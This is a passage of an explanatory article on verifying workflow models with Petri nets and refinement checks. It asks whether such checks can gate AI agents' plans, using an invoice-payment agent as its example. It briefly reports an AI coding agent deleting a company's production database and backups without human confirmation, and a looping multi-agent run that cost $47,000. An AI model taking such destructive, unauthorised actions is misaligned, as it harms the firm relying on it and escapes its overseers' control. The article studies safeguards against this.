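# Checking a workflow model before generating code, and whether the check carries over to AI agents' plans

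## The question: can a check made on a diagram be made on an AI agent's plan?

Process-model verification is a branch of software engineering that checks diagrams of work for design errors. A company draws the steps it follows to handle an order, a loan application or an insurance claim. A program translates the drawing into a mathematical object and searches that object for errors. Only a drawing that passes becomes running software. Much of the field developed in the 1990s around workflow management systems, the office software that routes each case from one employee or application to the next. Its most common target was the deadlock, a state in which the work is unfinished but no further step is possible.

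AI agents now do the same kind of office work, including moving money. Could a similar check serve as a gate for them? A gate is a check that a workflow or plan must pass before anything executes.

### Draw, check, generate

*Detecting, Understanding, and Fixing Control-Flow Errors in Business Process Models* (Favre, 2014) illustrates all the stages with a small order-handling process. The company identifies the customer, then retrieves the customer's record or, for a new customer, creates one. Gold customers get 2% off the bill and a free gift. New customers also get the gift. Finally, the company adds taxes.

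In the drawing, boxes stand for activities and diamonds for routing. An empty diamond is a choice, so exactly one of its outgoing branches runs. A diamond with a plus sign starts all its outgoing branches in parallel. Where branches come together again, it is a join, and the case continues only after every incoming branch has finished. Once each symbol has an exact meaning like this, the drawing is a workflow model that a computer can analyze.

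This model has a flaw that is easy to overlook. For an existing customer who is not a gold customer, only one of the branches leading into the last join becomes active, but the join needs all of them. The taxes are never added to the bill and the order hangs, which is a deadlock. Favre also describes the opposite fault. For a new customer who is also a gold customer, two active branches would meet at an empty diamond, which does not synchronize them, so everything after it could run twice. A repeated payment would do more harm than a repeated free gift.

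Favre points out that the double gift is a false alarm, because no customer can be both new and gold. The checkers of the time ignored the data behind each choice and treated every combination of answers as possible.

The usual method for finding a deadlock by machine starts by turning the drawing into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens mark how far a case has got. A step can occur only when each of its input places holds a token; it then removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. Van der Aalst's *Verification of Workflow Nets* works through the example of a car-insurance claim. The insurer checks the policy and contacts the garage, in either order, and then either pays or sends a letter of rejection. This net has only seven reachable states: the claim has come in, both inquiries are open, one of the two is done (which gives two states), both are done, the decision is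 due, and the case is closed. With so few states, a person could confirm by hand that the closed state can be reached from every other.

A checker does the same for larger nets, using more sophisticated methods when the list grows too long. It looks for deadlocks and also for livelocks, which are states from which the workflow can keep taking steps but can no longer finish. The field's standard criterion, workflow soundness, rules out both and also requires that every case finish cleanly and every step be usable.

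The last stage turns the checked model into something that runs. Favre describes two ways to do this: software can generate program code from the model, or a workflow engine can execute the model directly, passing each task in turn to the right person or application. Automatically generated code typically sets only the order of the activities, and someone has to supply the activities themselves as separate services.

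*Smart Contract Generation for Inter-Organizational Process Collaboration* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a single tool that checks a process diagram and generates a program from the result. The example is a product order that passes between a wholesaler, a manufacturer, a broker, a supplier and a carrier. Designers draw the collaboration in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation, the industry's common diagram standard), and the tool translates the diagram into a formal language and checks it. If the check fails, the designer gets a counterexample, a run of the process that goes wrong, and repairs the diagram. If it passes, the tool generates the program from the verified formal model rather than from the diagram.

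None of this requires the designer to know any mathematics. *A framework for verifying deadlock and nondeterminism in UML activity diagrams* (2019) presents a plug-in for a commercial drawing tool. The plug-in hides the translation and the check from the user, then shows on the diagram which path leads to the deadlock.

### Why the check comes first

The oldest reason to check early is that a defect takes less time and money to fix the earlier someone finds it. Favre takes this point from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who made it in 1976. In *Diagnosing Workflow Processes using Woflan*, Verbeek, Basten and van der Aalst write that a faulty workflow in operation can cause a business extra work, legal problems and dissatisfied customers. Yet when van der Aalst evaluated many of the workflow products of the day, he found none that could verify the absence of deadlock and livelock.

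Verbeek and colleagues collected designs for a travel agency from twenty groups of students, each design with about 60 tasks and other building blocks, and ran them through their checker, Woflan. Most of the designs contained several errors. In a second trial, a professional designer planted errors in a correct industrial workflow of more than 100 building blocks, without telling the researchers how many there were or of what type. The researchers found six of the seven. Both trials suggest that people who combine choices with parallel branches make mistakes they do not see, although students are not professionals and planted errors may differ from natural ones.

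Blockchains became a favourite setting for the verify-then-generate approach because mistakes there are difficult or impossible to repair later. *Optimized Execution of Business Processes on Blockchain* (García-Bañuelos, Ponomarev and colleagues, 2016) compiles a process model into a smart contract, a program that the machines of a blockchain network store and execute jointly. Once the network has accepted a block of records, changing or removing it is practically impossible, so the method starts from a model that is assumed to be sound. Xiong and colleagues also give this reason for checking first, noting that a contract generated from a deadlocked model is hard to repair after deployment.

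AI agents act under similar conditions. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, while trying to resolve a configuration error, deleted a company's production database and every backup within seconds. The agent's credential gave it too many rights, and no step required human confirmation. The data was recoverable only because of an internal snapshot. In another incident, a single run by a group of agents cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. The cause was a classic livelock. A "verify" step always sent the work back to an "analyze" step, and no path led from either step to the end of the workflow. Each step was well formed on its own, and the software that assembled them compiled the graph without an error.

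### From office workflows to AI agents

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. It can act when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, and a surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model.

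The running example is an agent that handles invoices. It has access to a mailbox, a file of purchase orders, a messaging tool and a bank account. It should read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, ask a manager for approval, and pay it.

Firms are already trying out such systems. *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* (Grant, 2026) describes an agent that compared suppliers, placed an order and paid for it, within set limits on spending and approval. Three months later, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices from start to finish. These systems rely heavily on the approval step. In most firms, the person who orders goods is not the person who approves the invoice, and a third person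 may release the money. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine those separate controls under one identity.

People use the word "agent" for systems with very different structures, and the differences matter a great deal for a gate. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which developers set the code paths in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. For checking before execution, agents need to be divided further by whether the model writes a plan first.

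In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the order of the steps: read, match, ask, pay. A language model may do the reading and draft the message to the manager, but it cannot move the payment ahead of the approval, because no path in the program allows it. The graph exists before the first invoice arrives, and Chen and colleagues observe that an analyst can extract it from the source code.

An agent writes a run-time plan only once it has a task. Suppose someone asks it to process this month's invoices from three suppliers, one of which delivered less than was ordered. The agent might write that it will read all three invoices, ask the warehouse about the short delivery, request approval for the other two invoices, and pay those. This is an agent plan, an explicit description of the actions an agent is to take, written before it takes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,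 2026) defines a plan more narrowly, as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ), each drawn from the agent's set of tools and tied to the state in which it is to occur. A plan can also have branches and parallel parts, in which case it looks much like a workflow model written by a machine.

The remaining possibility is a learned policy, a trained system that picks the next action from what it has seen so far, with no separate plan. The invoice agent opens an email, the model chooses a tool, and when the result comes back, the model chooses again. Whether it requests approval before paying depends on what it picks at that moment. Anthropic's guide describes agents as typically working this way, with models using tools in a loop based on feedback, often with a cap on the number of rounds and pauses for human review. Such a model may well write out the steps it will take, but unless the surrounding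 program enforces those steps, a gate that approves them does not constrain the payments.

Real systems mix these structures. A fixed workflow can contain a step where a learned policy runs freely, and a learned policy can call a fixed workflow as one of its tools.

### The transfer argument

Several groups have started to apply the check to AI agents. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool for verifying agent workflow graphs, tests for dead ends and reachable exits, and describes these properties as closely analogous to van der Aalst's workflow soundness. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) extends checking to plans made at run time. A language model writes a workflow for the task, and the agents execute it only after a validator accepts it. However, Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded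 safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

The argument for gating agents in this way is that verification made office workflows safer to automate, and agents carry out workflows, so verification should make agents safer too. This is an argument by analogy, and stated more carefully, it needs five premises.

1. Model: a finite model exists that covers what the system can do. For the invoice agent, someone would have to produce a description with finitely many states that leaves out no order in which the agent could read, ask and pay.

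2. Decision: an algorithm can decide on that model whether the property holds. The check would have to return a definite answer about the agent's plan, and do so before the invoice falls due.

3. Translation: what runs keeps to the model. The agent would have to carry out the plan that passed the gate, without adding, dropping or reordering steps.

4. Property: the property that the check establishes is the one that matters. The firm would have to check for what it fears, for example a payment without approval, which is a safety property (something bad never happens) and which a workflow free of deadlock can still violate.

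5. World: the steps and their surroundings behave as modelled. The reading step would have to return the amount that is on the invoice, an "approved" message would have to come from a manager with the authority to send it, and the bank would have to pay once when instructed once.

Model and Decision together give a theorem about a mathematical object. Translation extends the theorem to the running program, and World extends it from the program to the bank account. Property determines whether the result should matter to the firm.

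The older field relied on the same premises, though it could often give them little attention. Van der Aalst assumes fairness, roughly that no option which keeps coming up is passed over forever, to conclude from "the case can always still complete" that "the case will complete". He considers this reasonable because the choices are made by people, applications and outside parties, who should not keep a case looping forever. That is a claim about the world outside the net, and in the invoice agent a language model makes some of those choices.

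A check can still be worth running when one of the five premises fails, because the problems it flags may well deserve a repair, but a clean result then proves little. All five premises must hold to guarantee that a plan that passes the check cannot go wrong in the respect checked. A fixed workflow, a run-time plan and a learned policy may each fail to meet a different premise.

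## What the check on a workflow model proves

A workflow checker's guarantee covers only what the Petri net it checks contains. The steps in the net are called transitions, and arrows run only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. In a workflow, a transition usually stands for a task, and a token in a place stands for a condition that currently holds, such as "this invoice is waiting for approval".

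Formally, a net is a triple (P, T, F), where P is a finite set of places, T is a finite set of transitions, and F is the set of arrows between them. A marking M records how many tokens each place holds. For a transition t, •t denotes the places with an arrow into t, and t• denotes the places that t has an arrow to. The transition can fire when each place in •t holds at least one token, written M ≥ •t. Firing changes the marking to M − •t + t•. When several transitions can fire, the rule doesn't specify which one does, so a checker has to consider them all.

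In *Workflow Verification*, van der Aalst defines a workflow net as a Petri net with one start place that no arrow enters and one end place that no arrow leaves. Every other place and transition must lie on a path from start to end. A new case begins as a single token in the start place.

A correct net for the invoice process could work as follows. *Read* takes the token from *start* and puts one token in *to match* and another in *to approve*. *Match* moves the first to *matched*, and *approve* moves the second to *approved*. *Pay* needs both tokens and puts one in *end*. This example omits refusals to keep the net small. Matching and approval can happen in either order, which gives six reachable markings.

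### Three conditions and two faulty invoice processes

Workflow soundness, in the original definition that van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues restate in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, consists of three conditions:

- Option to complete: from every marking that the net can reach, it can still reach the marking with one token in the end place and none anywhere else.
- Proper completion: once a token is in the end place, there are no other tokens.
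- No dead transitions: for every transition, some reachable marking allows it to fire.

The first condition requires only that completion stay possible, not that it happen. It also implies the second, because no transition can remove a token from the end place and every transition that fires puts a token somewhere. A net with one token in the end place and others elsewhere can therefore never get rid of the others, so it fails the first condition.

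Now suppose the designer changes the process so that invoices citing a purchase order go to matching and all others go to the manager. *Read* now puts a single token in a place called *to sort*, and *match* and *approve* both take their token from there, so only one of them can fire. The designer forgets to change *pay*, which still needs a token in both *matched* and *approved*. After *read* and *match*, the only token is in *matched*, so neither *pay* nor anything else can fire, and the supplier never gets the money. If *approve* fires instead, the net gets stuck in the same way. This is a deadlock, which breaks the option to complete and makes *pay* a dead transition.

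A different slip produces the opposite fault. The designer keeps matching and approval parallel, but draws both branches into one place, *ready to pay*, from which *pay* needs only one token. One possible run goes as follows:

| Transition that fires | Where the tokens are afterwards |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | *start* |
| *read* | *to match*, *to approve* |
| *match* | *ready to pay*, *to approve* |
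| *pay* | *end*, *to approve* |
| *approve* | *end*, *ready to pay* |
| *pay* | *end*, *end* |

The first payment goes out before the manager has approved anything, and the second pays the same invoice again. Proper completion fails at the first payment, when a token reaches the end place while the approval request is still open. No run of this net gets stuck before the end, so checking only for deadlocks would miss the fault.

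Van der Aalst's design rule covers both mistakes. A parallel split should end in a join that waits for all branches, and a choice should end in a simple merge. Breaking the rule is a useful warning sign, but the rule does not define workflow soundness. He gives the example of a complaints process that mixes the two pairings and is still sound.

### Linking the end back to the start

Van der Aalst's theorem replaces the three conditions, which would be awkward to check separately, with two properties that Petri net researchers had already studied for years. The theorem uses a linked net, which is the original net plus one transition that takes a token from the end place and puts one in the start place, as if a new case began whenever the old one finished. The original net is sound exactly when the linked net, starting with one token in the start place, is live and bounded. A net is live if,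 from every reachable marking, every transition can become possible again. (This differs from a "liveness property", which requires that something good eventually happens.) A net is bounded if no place ever holds more than some fixed number of tokens.

The proof starts from a sound workflow net. Wherever a case stands, it can finish with a single token in the end place. The new transition then restores the starting position, from which some run reaches each transition, so the linked net is live. It is also bounded. If tokens could pile up without limit, the net could get from some marking M to a marking M + X, where X is the extra tokens. Some sequence of steps leads from M to a single token in the end place. The same steps would work from M + X, because extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, but would leave X behind, which proper completion forbids.

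Conversely, suppose that the linked net is live and bounded. Because it is live, the linking transition can always become possible again, so every case can still get a token to the end place. If other tokens were left over, the next round would start with them in place. Repeating the same steps would add as many again each round, and the number of tokens would eventually exceed any bound. So the token in the end place must be the only one left. Because the net is live, it also has no dead transitions.

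In the double-payment net, firing *read*, *match* and *pay* leaves one token in *end* and one in *to approve*. The new transition, *next invoice*, then moves the token in *end* back to *start*. Each round of these steps leaves another token in *to approve*, so the linked net is unbounded and the workflow is unsound. The deadlocked version never has more than one token in any place, but it is not live, because nothing can fire after *match*. The correct version cycles through its six markings and is both live and bounded.

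### What the checker explores and reports

The most direct method is to list every marking the net can reach. The checker starts with one token in the start place, fires each transition that can fire, records any new markings, and repeats this from each of them until it finds no more. If it reaches a marking that has all the tokens of an earlier one on the same path plus some extras, it can stop. The steps between the two could repeat forever, adding tokens each time, so the net is unbounded.

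Such lists can get very long. Ten parallel tasks, each either done or not done, give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Woflan, the checker from Eindhoven that Verbeek and colleagues tried out on student designs, imports processes from four workflow products and translates them into Petri nets. Because the lists can get so long, it first checks the structure of the net: whether it is a workflow net, whether sequential threads of control cover it, and whether any splits and joins are mismatched. It then looks for places where tokens can pile up and for tasks that are dead or not live.

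The verdict "unsound" alone is little help to a designer whose net fails. Woflan can generate runs that lead to the root of the error, which Verbeek and colleagues call behavioral error sequences. For the double-payment net, the steps *read*, *match*, *pay* would be enough to show the designer that payment can happen while the approval is still open. Favre's tool shows the faulty structure on the diagram, along with a shortened run that triggers the error.

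The designer still has to decide how to repair an error. *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues, 2007) describes a process for issuing quality certificates in which a simple merge closes a parallel split, the same mistake as in the double payment. The checker's warnings lead to the faulty connectors. Changing the split to a choice, or the merge to a join that waits for both branches, would pass the check, but only someone who knows the process can tell which repair is right. In the invoice process, changing the parallel split to a choice would remove the double payment but would also let the firm pay some invoices without approval.

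When a checker explores runs, one fault can also hide another. No run of the deadlocked invoice process gets past *pay*, so a checker that only follows runs cannot find a second fault after it. Prinz and Choi, in *BPMNinvest*, mention this blocking as a known drawback of exploring the state space. Their tool instead analyzes the structure of the diagram and gives feedback after every change. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that also works while the designer is still drawing, and it suggests fixes.

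### What the check costs

Workflow soundness is decidable, meaning a single algorithm can correctly determine whether any given workflow net is sound. How long this takes depends on the kind of net.

For free-choice nets, the check takes polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the net's size. In a free-choice net, any two transitions that share an input place have exactly the same input places, so whether a choice is open never depends on how far a parallel branch has got. Diagrams that consist only of exclusive choices, parallel splits and the matching kinds of joins are always free-choice. Van der Aalst evaluated many workflow products, and only one let designers draw a process that was not free-choice. The invoice process would stop being free-choice if, for example, it had an *escalate* step that takes the token from *matched* when the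 manager is slow. *Pay* and *escalate* would both need that token, but *pay* also needs the one in *approved*, so whether there is a choice between them would depend on when the manager answers.

The complexity of checking soundness for arbitrary workflow nets remained unclear for about two decades. Van der Aalst had warned that the problem might be intractable because liveness and boundedness are each very hard to decide, and some later authors cited this as if it settled the question. But two properties can be hard to decide separately and easy to decide together, as Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) point out in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*. In free-choice nets, for example, deciding boundedness alone is very hard, while deciding boundedness and liveness together takes only polynomial time.

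Blondin and colleagues then proved that workflow soundness is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide it using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The obstacle had been liveness, which in general is at least as hard to decide as whether a Petri net can get from one given marking to another. The computation needed for that problem grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The proof avoids this by replacing liveness with the condition that the linked net can always return to its starting marking. A workflow is sound exactly when the linked net meets this condition, is bounded, and has no dead transitions, and all three properties can be checked in exponential memory.

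The same paper also covers a stricter criterion, generalised soundness. It requires that, for every k, k tokens in the start place can always become exactly k tokens in the end place, as if k cases passed through the net at once. This is no harder to check, even though it must hold for infinitely many values of k. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough.

These results concern plain workflow nets, but many workflow languages also let a designer cancel work in progress. If a supplier withdraws an invoice, a *withdraw* step has to remove the remaining tokens wherever they are. Petri nets express this with reset arcs, which remove however many tokens a place holds when a transition fires. Van der Aalst and colleagues report that soundness is undecidable for workflow nets with reset arcs, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every such net. The proof of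 the theorem also fails, because a reset can remove leftover tokens at the last moment, so a sound net no longer has to be bounded.

Generalised soundness, which requires a net to be sound for every number of cases, was the one criterion that might still have been decidable. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is undecidable too. The paper also identified a decidable property that every net with generalised soundness has, and that guarantees a single case can always complete. By testing for this property, an algorithm can correctly report either that a single case can always complete or that the net lacks generalised soundness. In the worst case, the computation takes astronomically long.

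The undecidability is less of a problem for most office processes, because it arises only when a net combines cancellation with places that can collect unlimited tokens. If no place ever holds more than one token, a net with n places has at most 2ⁿ markings, and a checker can list them all, even if the net has reset arcs. The Decision premise can then fail only if there are too many markings to list in the time available.

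### How often real models fail, and how fast the check is

The best-known field data come from the SAP reference model, a collection of process diagrams that SAP published as a blueprint for companies installing its business software. Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues automatically translated the 604 diagrams that describe actual processes into a workflow language with an exact meaning, then ran a checker on the translations. They found errors in at least 34 diagrams, or 5.6%. Asset accounting had 7 faulty diagrams out of 43, compared with 1 out of 76 in sales and distribution.

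These figures are a lower bound because the researchers used a lenient criterion, relaxed soundness, which requires only that each step take part in at least one run that finishes properly. A process can therefore pass even if other runs deadlock. The researchers chose this criterion because designers often draw the expected course of events and leave out the exceptions.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics* (Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst), applied a stricter test to a larger collection of 2,003 diagrams, all by practitioners. It combined a fast but incomplete checker with a slower one that explores every reachable state, and counted a diagram as faulty if a run could get stuck or finish improperly.

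| Collection | Diagrams | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Austrian financial industry | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| All | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

The share of models counted as faulty depends heavily on the criterion. On the same 604 SAP diagrams, the count rose from 34 to 126 when the criterion changed. Many of these diagrams served as documentation or templates, so a fault in one did not necessarily stop a running system.

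Larger diagrams were also more likely to contain errors. Diagrams without errors had 18 nodes on average, and diagrams with errors had 43. More than half of those with at least 48 nodes were faulty. The financial collection had the smallest share of faulty diagrams, and its diagrams were, on average, the most sequential and the most regularly structured. Size and structure can't replace the check, though. In the first SAP study, a statistical model that used only such counts identified just 8 of the 34 faulty diagrams. It classified 95.2% of all diagrams correctly, but labeling every diagram correct would have scored 94.4%.

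Many of the SAP errors were mismatched splits and joins, as in the two faulty invoice processes. Others had a less obvious cause. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe diagrams in which one part dealt with a vacant position and another with the applications for it. The process assumed one application per position and deadlocked when there were several. An invoice process could deadlock in the same way if one invoice covered three deliveries. *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* lists simpler mistakes, dangling nodes and surplus arrows at tasks, as the most common syntax errors in BPMN diagrams.

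The worst-case complexity rarely matters for models like these. In *Analysis on Demand*, Fahland and colleagues checked 735 industrial process models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields for deadlocks and for missing synchronization, the fault behind the double payment. They compared three approaches: Woflan, a general Petri net model checker called LoLA, and a method that cuts the diagram into single-entry, single-exit fragments. Such models can be checked within a few milliseconds, fast enough to run the check while someone is still drawing. That would also be fast enough for a gate that checks a new plan before every task, if the plans resembled these models.

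### What the net leaves out

The invoice net has a transition called *pay* but no amount, due date or bank account. Van der Aalst leaves out such data deliberately. Modelling the data behind each decision would mean modelling the people and applications that produce it, and nobody can describe their behaviour completely. The net therefore allows any branch to be taken at each choice.

Leaving the data out of the net is a cautious simplification for questions about the order of steps. As long as the net allows at least every sequence that the real process can follow, a sequence that is impossible in the net is impossible in reality. If no run of the net reaches *pay* before *approve*, the real process can't either, whatever the invoice amounts. But leaving out the data can hide cases that never finish. Suppose the software sends invoices under $1,000 to automatic matching and invoices over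 $1,000 to the manager. An invoice for exactly $1,000 satisfies neither condition and gets stuck, although in the net one of the two branches can always fire. Van der Aalst argues that soundness without the data carries over to the process with the data, but only under a fairness assumption, which this invoice violates.

The net also models each case in isolation. Tokens don't show which case they belong to, so if two invoices shared one net, the match for the first and the approval for the second would together allow a payment. Workflow systems avoid this by keeping cases apart, but cases can still compete for shared resources. Two invoices might each reserve half of the remaining budget and wait for the other half, leaving both stuck even though the workflow is sound. Extended nets can represent shared resources, and colored Petri nets attach data to the tokens, but van der Aalst and colleagues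 warn that analysis then tends to become intractable.

The model also leaves out time. In van der Aalst's complaints process, a customer has two weeks to return a questionnaire. The net has one transition for processing the questionnaire and another for the timeout, but it doesn't represent the two weeks. Van der Aalst assumes that every outside event a transition waits for will happen eventually. If a manager never opens the approval request, a token stays in *to approve* forever, but the net is still sound because *approve* could fire at any moment. Soundness also doesn't establish whether the firm will pay before the invoice is due.

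Finally, the net doesn't model what happens inside a step. Van der Aalst leaves this out because a workflow system can start an application or alert an employee, but cannot control how either does the work. In the net, *pay* removes two tokens and adds one, so the marking afterwards is the same whether the bank sends $500 to the supplier or $50,000 to a stranger.

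## What survives the translation from model to code

The Translation premise requires the running system to keep to the checked model. In code generation, that system is a program, so an engineer can compare two fixed objects, the model and the program text. But "keep to" can be defined precisely in more than one way, and under at least one accepted definition, a program can keep to a deadlock-free model and still deadlock.

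### Doing only what the model allows

Computer scientists call a program that keeps to its model a refinement of it. The simplest version compares traces. A trace is a finite sequence of visible actions that a system can perform from its start, leaving out internal steps that nobody outside can observe. Laveaux, Groote and Willemse (2019), in *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking*, give the standard definition. A program P refines a model M in traces if every trace of P is also a trace of M:

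traces(P) ⊆ traces(M)

The correct invoice net has eight traces, from the empty trace ⟨⟩ up to the two complete runs, ⟨*read*, *match*, *approve*, *pay*⟩ and ⟨*read*, *approve*, *match*, *pay*⟩. A program that always matches an invoice before asking for approval has only five of these traces, so it refines the net.

Trace refinement preserves every safety property of the visible actions. If the program could pay before the manager approves, that run would be one of its traces and therefore also a trace of the model, which the checker has already ruled out.

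Freedom from deadlock does not carry over in the same way. A program that does nothing has only the empty trace, which belongs to every model, so the program refines every model even though it is stuck from the start. A program that reads the invoice, matches it, gets the approval and then hangs also refines the invoice net. Both programs meet the requirement never to pay without approval, because they never pay at all.

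### Recording what a program can refuse

To catch the stuck program, the comparison has to cover what a program can refuse as well as what it can do. A failure is a pair (ρ, X), where ρ is a trace and X is a set of actions. A program has this failure if, after performing ρ, it can come to rest in a state where it accepts no action in X. Coming to rest means that it has no internal steps left to take. P refines M in failures if both inclusions hold:

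failures(P) ⊆ failures(M) and traces(P) ⊆ traces(M)

A deadlock after the trace ρ is the failure (ρ, Act), where Act is the set of all actions. If the model has no such failure, neither does any program that refines it. The plain invoice net refuses every action after payment, so the designer first has to distinguish finishing from deadlock. The linked net from van der Aalst's theorem does this by starting a new invoice whenever one ends. The program that does nothing has the failure (⟨⟩, Act), which the linked net doesn't have, so the comparison rejects the program.

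Laveaux and colleagues use a cash machine as their example. In the model, a customer requests twenty, and the machine hands out either one twenty or two tens, then waits for the next request. One implementation hands out a single twenty and stops permanently. It passes the trace comparison but fails the failures comparison, because after the payout it refuses every action, which the model never does.

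Failures refinement can be stricter than a designer wants. It rejects the harmless program that always matches first, because that program refuses *approve* after *read*, when the net would accept it. The designer can permit such programs by stating in the model that the program chooses the order. The model may then refuse either action after *read*, but never both, and freedom from deadlock still carries over.

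A second cash machine polls the bank over an unreliable connection and may keep polling forever. Failures refinement accepts this machine because it never comes to rest, so there is no refusal to record. A third relation, failures-divergences refinement, also compares the points at which a system can keep running internally forever, and it rejects the machine. Laveaux and colleagues observe that the customer may not be able to tell such a machine from a deadlocked one.

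### A correct refinement that deadlocks

The gap between traces and refusals also shows up in engineering practice. The University of Southampton worked with AWE, the British nuclear weapons establishment, to develop CODA, a framework for designing embedded systems. A CODA model consists of variables and events, and each event has a guard, a condition that must hold before the event can occur. The designer starts with an abstract model and adds detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version introduces no new traces.

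Making a guard stricter can only remove traces, so the proof still succeeds. But if the guards become too strict, the system can reach a state in which no event is possible. *Modelling and Refinement in CODA* (Butler, Colley and colleagues, 2013) reports from its case studies that accidentally strengthened guards can give a correct refinement that deadlocks. In the invoice process, adding the condition "amount below $10,000" to *pay* would be enough to cause this. Matched and approved invoices for $10,000 or more would then wait forever.

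The washing machine model can get stuck in another way. The control panel can send a start message at any time, including during a wash. CODA's clock cannot advance until a component has received every message that is due. If the machine has no event for receiving a start message during a wash, the clock stops and so does the rest of the model. The designers therefore added an event, *ignoreStart*, that receives the unwanted message and does nothing else.

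Butler and colleagues checked for deadlock separately from the refinement proofs. The check could not be exhaustive because the clock counts upward without limit, giving the model infinitely many states. They instead searched until every transition had occurred, which they say gives confidence but is not a proof.

### Two programs that send before they receive

Deadlock can also arise from how programs exchange messages. Suppose one program matches invoices and another handles approvals. Each sends its result to the other and then waits for the other's result.

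With unbounded message queues, this always works. The matching program and the approval program each put a message in a queue, continue without waiting, and then receive the other's message. The two sends can happen in either order, and so can the two receives, which gives four possible runs, all of which finish.

Now suppose a send must wait until the receiver is ready. The matching program and the approval program are each at a send, waiting for the other to receive, so they deadlock at the first step. The only trace is the empty one, because no send ever completes. This version is therefore still a trace refinement of the version with queues. Failures refinement would reject it, because it refuses everything at the start.

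Many real systems lie between these two extremes. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, is a standard for programs that run on parallel computers. Its ordinary send copies the message to a buffer if there is room and otherwise waits. The MPI Forum's *Semantics of Point-to-Point Communication* includes this exchange and labels it erroneous, because it finishes only if the system can buffer at least one of the two messages. A developer who tests the invoice programs with short messages might see no problem until someone attaches a large scan.

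The order of operations determines which versions are safe:

| What the two programs do first | With enough queue space | When a send must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | finish | deadlock |
| One sends, the other receives | finish | finish |
| Both receive | deadlock | deadlock |

*Deadlock Freedom for Asynchronous and Cyclic Process Networks* (2021) finds the same pattern using a method that assigns priorities to messages. Its two kinds of node can be combined in four ways. Three of these combinations are free of deadlock when sends do not block, but only two are when sends block.

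The MPI Forum advises writing programs that would still run correctly if every send had to wait. *DafnyMPI* (Fedchin, Mejr and colleagues, 2025) instead models sends that may or may not block, so a proof of deadlock freedom holds however much buffer space there is. The programmer has to specify the communication pattern in advance and give the messages numbered tags. The proof then shows that the process waiting on the lowest-numbered message eventually gets its matching operation. Others avoid the problem by deriving each program from one global description, an approach that also exists for agents' plans.

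### One tool chain from model to code

Dezyne, a language for machine control software from the Dutch company Verum, combines modelling, checking and code generation. *Formalising the Dezyne Modelling Language in mCRL2*, by Van Beusekom, Groote and colleagues, describes the steps from a designer's model to a verification result.

The designer writes a component and a separate interface that describes how the component should behave toward its user. In the paper's small example, a controller is initially off. When it receives a start command, it starts an actuator and changes state. If the actuator then reports a failure, the controller passes the report on and returns to off. The designer marks as illegal the events that should never happen in a given state, such as a second start command.

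A translator numbers the model's statements and turns them into equations in mCRL2, a formal language for communicating processes. It also has to add the generated code's execution rules. A Dezyne component handles one outside event at a time, and events that arrive from lower-level components in the meantime wait in a queue. Without these rules, the checker would analyze a system that behaves differently from the code.

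The mCRL2 tools then list the reachable states and check whether the component, combined with the interfaces of the lower-level components it uses, is a failures-divergences refinement of its own interface. Because interfaces stand in for the lower-level components, the checker never has to explore the whole machine. The largest industrial model had 8,169 lines and about 11 million states, which took 275 seconds to generate and check. An earlier translation with the same meaning produced 36 million states and took 2,069 seconds.

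When the check fails, the tools can produce a counterexample. If the designer of the controller had also marked the actuator's failure report as illegal after a start, the counterexample would be a start command followed by the illegal failure report. The designer corrects the model and runs the check again, and Dezyne generates code in a language such as C or C++ from the corrected version.

The refinement check compares two models, so its result applies to the running code only if the translators to mCRL2 and to C or C++ are both correct. Van Beusekom and colleagues tested the mCRL2 translation on 168 component models and 224 interface models. In every case, the resulting state spaces matched those from Verum's own translation to another checker, FDR. Two independently written translators are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so this is good evidence, though not proof, that the mCRL2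 translation is correct. The comparison did not cover the translator to C or C++. The project took more than one person-year, much of it spent finding out exactly how Dezyne models execute.

The checker can also be wrong. The refinement check that the team added to mCRL2 followed a published algorithm by Wang and others. Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, two of whom had worked on the Dezyne project, later showed that this algorithm was flawed for failures-divergences refinement and published a corrected one.

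### What other methods leave to trust

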